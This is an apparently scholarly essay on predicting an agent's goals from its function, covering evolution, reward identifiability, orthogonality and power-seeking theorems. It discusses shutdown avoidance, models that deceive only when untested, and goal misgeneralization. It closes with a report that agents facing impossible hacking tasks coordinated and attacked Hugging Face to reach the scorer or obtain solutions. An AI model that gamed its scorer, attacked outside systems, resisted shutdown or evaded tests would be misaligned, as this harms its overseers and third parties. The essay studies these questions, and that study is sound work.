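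In a later work, Tooby and Cosmides put their view in its best-known form: organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with food. If our sense of taste maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against views like that of Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species follows from one deep rule, such as raising as many offspring as possible, applied to different circumstances. If he was right, it would be easy to infer an organism's goal from the function it performs, because the two would be the same.

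A chess program both executes instructions and plays to win. These descriptions are compatible, because "executing" describes how something works and "maximizing" describes what it achieves. But they lead to different predictions in new conditions. A good chess program searches for a win even in positions that nobody has reached before, whereas our taste buds still make us favor sugar and fat in a supermarket, where eating a lot of them can reduce our fitness.

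Any animal that evolved can also be expected to pursue proxies. A creature choosing between two fruits can't wait to see how many grandchildren each will bring, so its choice has to depend on something it can detect at the time. Intelligence loosens this constraint, because a planner can consider distant effects, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning relies on categories that evolved in ancestral conditions.

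Could an observer have worked out our proxies in advance? Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the pressure alone would not have been enough. As Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them, it would have been very hard to foresee our fondness for ice cream, contraceptive sex and the artificial sweetener sucralose, or the peacock's fondness for huge colourful tails. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the same conclusion about AI systems that developers grow by training. (Whether the human example carries over to machine training is a separate dispute.)

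The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the two writers offer an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the claim that prediction would have been "very hard", because nobody has tried predicting without already knowing the answer.

The difficulty of predicting these examples also depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knew only that our ancestors needed energy could not have said whether they would come to crave sweetness, warmth or a full stomach. Someone who also knew that they ate ripe fruit, and that the tongue recognizes sugar by the shape of its molecules, could have predicted a taste for sweetness and guessed that some other molecule would trigger it too. This observer still could not have named sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that selection pressure alone does not settle the goal,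 but an observer who also knew the ancestral environment and the available senses could have narrowed the possibilities considerably.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The same problem can be stated exactly in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

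Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that we can change the reward without changing which policies are optimal. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history, almost all the terms we added cancel, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it started.

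Suppose a frog can be in the water or on the bank, and at each step it can stay or move. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the bank and 0 for each that ends in the water. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(water) = 0 and Φ(bank) = 2.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water to bank | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Bank to bank | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Bank to water | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
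| Water to water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward is positive for time spent on the bank. The new one is positive for arriving there, negative for leaving, and zero for staying. Under both, the best plan is to go to the bank, if not already there, and stay. Starting from the water, this plan is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under the original reward and 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2 under the new one. Starting from the bank, it is worth 2 under the original reward and 0 under the new one.

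This ambiguity is fairly harmless for prediction. The two frogs will behave the same way in any environment with the same discount rate, so we might as well say that they have the same goal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more troublesome kind of ambiguity, called *S′-redistribution*. When an action can have several outcomes, an agent's choice depends only on the average reward, so we can move reward from one outcome to another without changing the choice, as long as the average stays the same.

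Three hypothetical frogs live in the pond described earlier, where 99% of specks are flies and the rest are seeds. None can tell a fly from a seed until it has swallowed it, and each values doing nothing at 0.5. The first frog values a fly at 1 and a seed at 0, the second values either at 0.99, and the third values a fly at 0 and a seed at 99. All three expect 0.99 from a snap, so all three snap. If the share of flies then falls to 10% and the frogs learn the new odds, the first expects only 0.1 and stops snapping. The second still expects 0.99 and the third now expects 89.1, so both continue.

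Skalse and colleagues proved that there is no limit to this. Wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one, we can choose any average rewards for the agent's actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits all the old behaviour. The result requires that rewards can depend on outcomes. If a frog could value only the act of snapping, there would be no reward to redistribute among outcomes, but most goals that we would want to predict concern outcomes.

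An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent reveals more, because it sometimes errs but makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in such an agent if and only if they differ by a potential, by S′-redistribution, or by both. Even unlimited observation in one environment cannot reduce the ambiguity further.

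Observing an agent in several environments can settle which goal lies behind its behavior. Suppose we could measure exactly how much a snap is worth to the frog. Let f be the value of a fly and g the value of a seed. In the first pond, we find that 0.99f + 0.01g = 0.99. In another pond, where half the specks are seeds, 0.5f + 0.5g = 0.5. The only solution is f = 1 and g = 0, so this frog wants flies.

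We can't make even the first measurement of an unobserved agent. We know only that its ancestors behaved well enough to survive, and many more reward functions would explain that. The second pond suggests that we could infer more from this history if the ancestors had succeeded in many environments, with food, flies and dark specks occurring in different combinations. Selection would then have removed more of the goals that worked in only one environment.

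### What is possible and what is probable

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The usual argument is that predicting the results of an action and ranking those results are separate tasks. A chess program that searches for winning moves can search just as skilfully for losing ones if we reverse the sign of its scores, and more knowledge of chess would not give it a reason to change back.

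Critics reply that an agent can only have goals that it can represent. A roundworm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the limit entirely. Any agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to simplify it, so some goals will always be too complicated for it. This objection refutes a careless version of the thesis, but careful versions already make an exception for goals that are themselves too hard to represent or compute. A mind that can design spacecraft can still represent an enormous number of goals that we would find bizarre.

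The critics also argue that selection shapes an agent's beliefs and goals together, because neither is useful without the other. A frog benefits from wanting flies rather than seeds only if its eye can distinguish them, and the ability to distinguish them helps only if the frog acts on the difference. On this view, goals develop alongside the concepts they need, and both have to serve whatever the selection process rewards. Animals that deal with the same partners repeatedly may even come to value cooperation for its own sake. If the critics are right, we should expect a much narrower range of goals than the range that could exist.

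It is unclear how much knowing an agent's function narrows the range of goals it might have. Proxy goals have to serve the function only in past conditions, and concepts that evolved for one purpose can support unrelated goals. People's ancestors needed to count and to track animals, and some people now devote their lives to number theory. Some also take vows of celibacy, even though human motivations evolved under selection for reproduction.

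The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and the argument from selection is about what is probable. Bayes' theorem makes the difference explicit. The probability that an agent has goal G, given that it performs function F, is

P(G | F) = P(F | G) · P(G) / P(F).

Here P(G) is how often the process that made the agent produces agents with goal G, before it removes those that fail. If the thesis is true, high intelligence alone does not make P(G) zero for most goals, but goals need not be equally common. Learning that the agent performs F rules out goals that would prevent F, such as a frog's desire to avoid small dark moving things. The relative odds of goals that perform F equally well don't change. If the process produces eight frogs that want specks for every one that wants flies, and both feed equally well, the odds remain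 eight to one after any amount of selection for feeding.

So neither side's thesis is enough to support its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that training seldom produces the goals its designers intended, and an optimist must also show that the goals that survive selection include ones we would welcome. Both claims are about P(G), and we can support them only by studying the process that produces the goals.

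Bostrom himself thought we could sometimes predict an artificial agent's goals, either from what its designers intended, if they are competent, or from the human mind it was copied from, if there was one. Some things are also useful for so many purposes that agents will seek them whatever they ultimately want. For example, a civilization might expand to relieve suffering or to own more stars, and we can make some predictions about it without knowing which.

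## What can be predicted without knowing the final goal

We can predict that a space probe will gather energy and avoid comets without knowing whether it wants to map every star or make as many copies of itself as possible. Either goal takes energy, and a collision with a comet would stop the probe from achieving it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that we can make similar predictions about advanced artificial agents, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. They expected agents with very different final goals to share a few instrumental ones. An agent should want to survive, because (in Stuart Russell's example) it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. It should want to preserve its goals, because an agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if somebody makes it stop wanting them. It should also want more knowledge, intelligence, technology and resources, because these help with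 almost any goal. Later writers often call the whole list *power*.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence claims that certain things would help most agents achieve their goals in most situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims because the second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to earn it because he values the time it would take more than the money.

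Arguments about catastrophic risk depend on a third claim, that agents will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly any want to rule the world.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that even the claim about usefulness depends on what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts of promotion supports the alarming conclusions.

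### One planet or several

The simplest argument for convergence needs no theory of power. A probe can land on planet A, where it will have to stay, or fly on to a system with n other planets and settle on the one it likes best. We know nothing about its tastes, so each of the n + 1 planets is equally likely to be its favourite. A is the favourite with probability 1/(n + 1), so the probe flies on with probability

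n/(n + 1).

The probability that the probe prefers a choice among the planets ahead to planet A is 75% with three planets ahead and 99% with 99. This result requires only that we have no reason to expect the probe to favour one planet over another, and that it never values two planets equally. If the probe had to choose between A and any particular one of the others, the odds would be even, so the higher probabilities come from having more planets to choose from.

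Flying on was free in this example. Suppose instead that each planet's value to the probe is a random number between 0 and 1, and that flying on costs c on the same scale. With three planets ahead, the probability of flying on is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

If c is 0.25, the probability falls to about 50%, and if c is 0.4, it falls to about 36%. So even when most agents would accept more options if they didn't have to give anything up, we can't predict that most would make a sacrifice to get them unless we know how much they care about the differences between outcomes and how much they dislike the sacrifice. Gallow notes that we can't assume the sacrifice is small for a very intelligent agent, because its size depends on what the agent wants, which we are supposed to know nothing about. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to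 acquire resources.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved more general results for *Markov decision processes*, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In their version, an agent moves among a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. The next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance. Each state has its own reward.

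There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action *tends to be optimal* compared with another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the other.

For example, suppose a robot can let someone switch it off permanently, or stay on and settle in either the kitchen or the garden. It plans so far ahead that only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 5, 2 and 1 to "off", "kitchen" and "garden". The robot does best to let itself be switched off in the two where "off" gets the 5, and to stay on in the other four.

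The theorems apply when the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. Here, "kitchen" is a copy of "off" because the robot can stay in either state forever. This condition is hard to meet in general, but much easier to meet when an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to avoid ending up in any particular state if it could stay in others instead. Programmers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. They tend to avoid dying in Pac-Man for the same reason, because death stops the game at a final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other board arrangements. Staying alive therefore tends to be optimal even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

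Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which we subtract because the agent is already there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A hallway that leads to both the kitchen and the garden has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

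The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most agents. In another of their examples, one road leads to a place with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can settle in any of three states. A second road leads to a place with a power of only 2/3, but it reaches two of those states more directly. The first road is a detour unless the third state is the best, so taking it is optimal only a third of the time.

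Turner and colleagues note that their theorems concern optimal policies, which real training seldom produces, and assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world, which is rarely true outside games. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad adds that power in their sense is just the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too, and we can't tell whether that is bad for people without knowing more about what the agent wants.

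### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three places to settle outside it, the same reasoning implies that 97% of random reward functions will send the agent to Dreamland. If that reasoning is right, telling artificial agents about Dreamland would solve the shutdown problem.

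An intelligent agent would more plausibly see little difference between counting the 40th sheep and counting the 41st, or between Dreamland and being switched off. If so, we can't use the number of states on each side to predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

I think Thorstad is right that a simple count of states shows very little. A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences that agents might care about. A running agent can affect the world in many such ways, whereas being switched off allows little variety. This seems sensible, but we need some idea of what agents are likely to care about before we can start counting.

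### Agents with random goals

Tarsney looks for a version of the argument that doesn't assume a reward at every step. He imagines a *random agent*, which maximizes expected utility but has a randomly generated utility function. We don't know exactly how the function is generated, only that the process meets three conditions. It treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and it almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

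Each option gives the agent access to certain *lotteries*, which assign a probability to every final outcome. An agent with more power can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney considers several ways to define "wider". He then asks how strongly convergent each kind of power is. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that gives more of it as the option that gives less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

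| Kind of power | Option B is more powerful than option A if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B offers every lottery that A offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B offers every lottery that A offers, with room to improve each of them in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | B would include A if we relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B would include A with room to spare if we relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

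To see how inclusion works, suppose option A takes a probe to the red star, while option B lets the probe choose between the red star and the white one. If the probe prefers the white star, it takes B. If it prefers the red star, the options are equally good and it picks at random. It therefore takes B 75% of the time, provided it never values the two stars equally.

With interiority, option B is better than option A for every agent that cares about the outcome at all. For example, suppose A gives a probe an equal chance of arriving at the red, white or blue star, while B lets it raise the chance of any one star to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. Whichever star the probe likes best, it can make arriving there more likely by choosing B. Money, energy and computing power may be somewhat similar, though few resources help with every goal.

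Tarsney defends some of the traditional list by inclusion. If a surviving agent can produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, then survival leaves open every outcome that death does. The same holds for free information, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. But real choices seldom fit this pattern. Information takes time to gather, and a probe that flies on usually can't come back to planet A.

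### More choice without more appeal

Permuted inclusion is meant to cover these more ordinary cases, where each option rules something out. It treats two sets of lotteries as equally powerful if relabeling the outcomes turns one into the other. This seems reasonable when we don't know what the agent wants, but Tarsney has a counterexample.

There are three possible outcomes. If the agent goes up, it gets them with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). If it goes down, it can choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two lotteries from going down, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery plus one more.

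An agent that values the three outcomes at 12, 6 and 0 gets 12/2 + 6/3 + 0 = 8 from going up, and 7 or 6 from the lower lotteries. An agent that values them at 6, 12 and 0 gets 7 from going up, and 8 or 9 from going down. The third outcome has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so it doesn't affect the choice. Agents go up if they prefer the first outcome to the second, and down if they prefer the second. Both preferences are equally likely, so a random agent goes down only half the time, even though going down gives it more choice.

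The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, whereas each extra planet in the earlier example might have been the probe's favourite. So to predict whether agents will pursue more options, we need to know whether the new options would attract agents that the old ones didn't.

### Why power doesn't rank every option

It would be convenient to have a measure of power that could compare any two options, so that random agents were always more likely to take the one that scored higher. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists. His proof uses two kinds of control over a lottery, which we can illustrate with four outcomes:

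- The agent vetoes one outcome, and the other three each get a probability of 1/3.
- The agent promotes one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each get 1/6.

An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 5/6 from the promotion. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the promotion. A random agent will therefore almost certainly take the veto if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the promotion if nearly all are hard to please. Neither assumption favours any particular outcome, so both are compatible with complete ignorance about which outcomes the agent likes. A measure that ranked either option above the other would be wrong about one of the two populations.

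These problems mostly disappear as agents approach *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

How much an agent will risk for absolute power still depends on what the agent can get without it. The hard-to-please agent would give up the promotion for a gamble on absolute power with less than a 50% chance of failure, even if failure meant an outcome worth 0. The easily pleased agent wouldn't give up its veto for a gamble with any chance of failure, because it already gets everything it wants. Tarsney concludes that convergence may help us predict a good deal about agents with a realistic chance of dominating everyone else, but rather little about agents in a world like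 ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it can ruin a quiet life.

An agent can also have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce only when people want different things and won't give way. Whether a power-seeking agent will disempower others therefore depends on what everyone wants and how they behave.

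### What random desires favour

Gallow also gives his agent random desires, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion, largely because he defines outcomes differently. In the red and white star example, Tarsney treats arriving at the red star as the same outcome whichever option the probe took. Gallow thinks a real agent might also care about how it got there. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to spend time gaining control of the world. If we count "red star directly" and "red star after a choice" as separate outcomes, then one option's outcomes never include another's. The probe then chooses between one outcome and two others, so it keeps its options open with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4.

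The bias towards having more choices is therefore smaller, but it remains. Gallow finds two more biases, one of which is towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values, so a sure thing is more likely than a gamble to be either the best or the worst option available. If an agent chooses between two sure things and a coin toss, all with different outcomes, and its desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each sure thing about 35% of the time.

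The other bias is towards preserving one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares about its desires as well as the prizes, there are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. Two of the three require keeping its desires, so an agent with random preferences keeps them with probability 2/3.

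Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. For example, a probe that stops wanting maps isn't irrational to stop making them. This seems right about what rationality requires at the moment of change. It is less clear that the argument affects the prediction that agents will try to preserve their goals, because a probe that still wants maps can foresee that changing its goals would lead to fewer maps, and may act to prevent the change.

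Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He uses a game of Russian roulette to illustrate the difference between having more choices and surviving. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if it lives, face the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If an agent with random desires chooses a whole plan and sticks to it, it is much more likely to pull the trigger in the first round than to take the safe option.

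This would be strange behavior for any agent we know. An agent with random desires can behave this way because it has no more reason to dislike being shot than to dislike anything else. Gallow can therefore use the example to show that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive, but it also raises the question of whether random desires are a good model of any real agent.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to choose it. Similarly, a small bias towards options that involve human extinction wouldn't make extinction the default. It isn't even obvious whether the biases favor extinction, since an agent tends to face more decisions when other people are around, and trying to get rid of those people could go wrong in unpredictable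 ways.

### Are real goals like random draws?

In all these results, a random draw of goals represents our ignorance of the agent's actual goals. Whether the results apply to a real agent depends on the process that gave it its goals, which the term P(G) represents in Bayes' theorem.

Thorstad illustrates this point with an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had an even chance of becoming one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. His upbringing made some values much more probable than others. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent with decent training data and some capacity for moral learning would also be unlikely to end up with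 rearranged values.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say their conclusion about arbitrary reward functions holds in the absence of other information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. Tarsney likewise says he hasn't shown that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. But he also thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact probability may not matter much for policy.

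Drawing goals at random can also mislead us by making them too disorderly. Real agents tend to value similar things similarly, but Gallow assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is no evidence of how much it likes any other. A probe that wants maps, for example, will like almost any world in which it makes more maps. In an online reply to critics, Gallow agrees that his way of distributing probabilities over desires is the right target for objections, and asks what should replace it.

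We could instead draw goals at random from those that concern the amount of something, such as maps, copies or paperclips. Agents with these goals could usually do more with more energy, so this would restore much of Bostrom's list. If we drew from goals that an agent can complete, such as delivering one quart of milk, we would have much less reason to expect the agent to seek resources. We can't determine which distribution to use from the mathematics, because that depends on which goals evolution or training produces.

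Natural selection gives us a better reason than any theorem about random goals to expect evolved agents to have an interest in survival. Their ancestors lived long enough to reproduce, and desires that often led to an early death would have become rare. But selection favours survival only as far as it helps spread an organism's genes. A worker honeybee dies after stinging a mammal in defence of the hive, and a salmon swims upstream to breed and then dies. In conditions like those an agent's ancestors faced, evolution is therefore a more reliable basis for prediction than instrumental convergence, and we can also use it to predict where exceptions will occur. Instrumental convergence is more useful in new conditions, where an alien that can plan might protect itself against dangers its ancestors never met.

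We can at least ask language models how they would pursue a goal. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that such systems understand instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost.

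The answer shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, which a simple score-maximizing program could not. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do as an agent, because nothing depended on its reply. A model that cared about people would have refused, but so would one that had only learnt which answers people approve of. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling us.

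Watching what an agent does when someone tries to switch it off would be more informative, but resistance could still have several explanations. The agent might value its own survival. It might want to finish its task and have noticed that it can't do so once it is off. Or it might have received conflicting instructions and given priority to the one about the task. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by changing the conditions, much as those working with the rats made the food unattractive. An agent that resists only for the sake of its task should stop resisting if another system will complete the work just as well. One that resists because its instructions conflict should stop once they say clearly that shutdown comes first. If the agent resists in both cases, it becomes more plausible that it values staying on for its own sake, which would make survival one of its final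 goals.

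## Design, training and market pressure on artificial agents

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent agent will want. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal. It may have inherited its goals from a human being. Or it may want things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources. The third ground only helps us predict instrumental goals, so for final goals we have to rely on design and inheritance.

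Without pressure from design, training and markets, an artificial agent could be harder to predict than an alien. Bostrom expects an evolved alien to have motives related to things like food, injury, predators or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of them, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. He adds that it would be easier to build an agent with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

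Developers often state the goals they want an agent to have. The AI company Anthropic, for example, gives its models a written "constitution" of ethical rules. It is much harder to find out whether developers succeed in giving an agent those goals. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could write out human values in full, because we rely on most of them without noticing. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. The developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, therefore rely mostly on training and hope that the model picks up the values they intended.

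Bostrom's discussion of inheritance concerned a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain, which might keep that person's motives even after someone made it much more intelligent, though copying errors or later changes could corrupt them. Language models inherit less directly, by learning from what people have written. A model learns to predict the next words, so if we ask it to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly say that this is wrong, as most writers would. Heylighen concludes that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, however intelligent it was, because nothing it had read would make that a plausible next step.

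Heylighen thinks a model's training texts are very unlikely to contain criminal plans. That is hard to believe of any large library, because people write thrillers, war histories and court reports. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, by contrast, argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that models trained on human writing will write deceptive text wherever deception fits the story. He cites the AI researcher Séb Krier's observation that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will declare its undying love in a romance novel.

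Both predictions are plausible for the situations that Heylighen and Boudry have in mind. A model trained on text inherits something closer to a repertoire of human motives than to one person's character. To predict which of these motives will guide its behaviour, we need to know its situation and how later training has changed the repertoire.

### What training, testing and the market demand

Three pressures act on a present-day AI system: the training objective, the developer's tests, and commercial adoption. Each demands a different function.

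A model is trained to get a high score. At first the score measures how well the model predicts text. Later, people rate its answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers may also give it tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to run correctly. In each case the model's function is to score well on the measure used. That usually means doing the task well, but a rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a checking program may have a loophole.

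To pass a developer's tests, a model must behave acceptably while it is being tested. Boudry regards these tests as a strong influence for good, because laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later releases. But laboratories can only select against deception that their tests reveal. If 20 out of 100 candidate models deceive their users, and ten of those 20 do so only when nobody is testing them, rejecting the ten that are caught reduces the share of deceivers from 20% to about 11% (10 out of 90). Repeating the tests would not reduce it further, because the remaining deceivers behave well whenever they are tested. Retraining a single model has the same weakness, because the developer can only correct behaviour that it sees.

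An AI product succeeds commercially only if people choose it and keep using it. Heylighen describes this as selection for usefulness and expects it to produce submissive systems rather than domineering ones. It can also produce flattery. He cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions or suicidal thoughts by agreeing with them. Customers' preference for a product is therefore only a rough guide to whether it benefits them.

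These demands can conflict. A flattering answer might please a rater and keep a customer subscribed but fail a developer's test for honesty. To predict an artificial agent's behaviour from "what works", we need to know what worked at each stage and how much each stage influenced the model.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if we know exactly which tests a model has passed, we cannot be sure how it will behave in other situations. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were trained on the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of a small final part of the network. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

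The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will predict that it does. The copies' accuracy on such sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

Ordinary tests contain few questions that distinguish a shortcut from the rule, so a model that uses the shortcut can score almost as well as one that uses the rule. If the two give the same answer to 99 of every 100 questions, the models' scores can differ by at most one percentage point. A test made up only of questions to which the shortcut and the rule give different answers would separate the models completely. The training data and the tests leave open which of several solutions a model has learnt, a problem researchers call *underspecification*.

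BERT was only judging sentences, but the same thing can happen with goals. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but tended to ignore the coin and run to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

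Nobody could have used the agents' training scores to tell which of the two goals they had, because both led to the coin. Somebody who knew how the agents learnt might still have guessed which was more likely, since "keep going right" is easier to learn than "find the small round object". As with the frogs that snapped at flies and seeds, the pressure didn't determine which goal would develop, but the learning process made one more probable.

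These systems were small, and developers had no way to explain to a CoinRun agent what the coin was for. Today's language models can process written instructions, and they often have a good deal of information about how developers test and train them. They can therefore represent both the developer's intended goal and the score used to measure it, and it matters which they pursue when the two conflict.

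### Do agents trained on scores want to score?

Suppose a developer trains agents on thousands of tasks and rewards them only for passing. The agents might come to care about passing, as we might predict from their function alone. They might also come to care about doing what the user asked, or just acquire useful habits, such as persistence. These all lead to the same behaviour on most tasks, because an honest solution is the easiest way to pass. The behaviour should differ when a task has no honest solution. We would then expect an agent that cares about the user's request to say that it has failed, and one that cares about passing to look for a way to cheat.

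OpenAI set up these conditions by accident in July 2026. It was running agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' recorded reasoning to find out why they did it. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

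The investigators had AI systems label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
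| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and about 30 acted mainly to find solutions or records.

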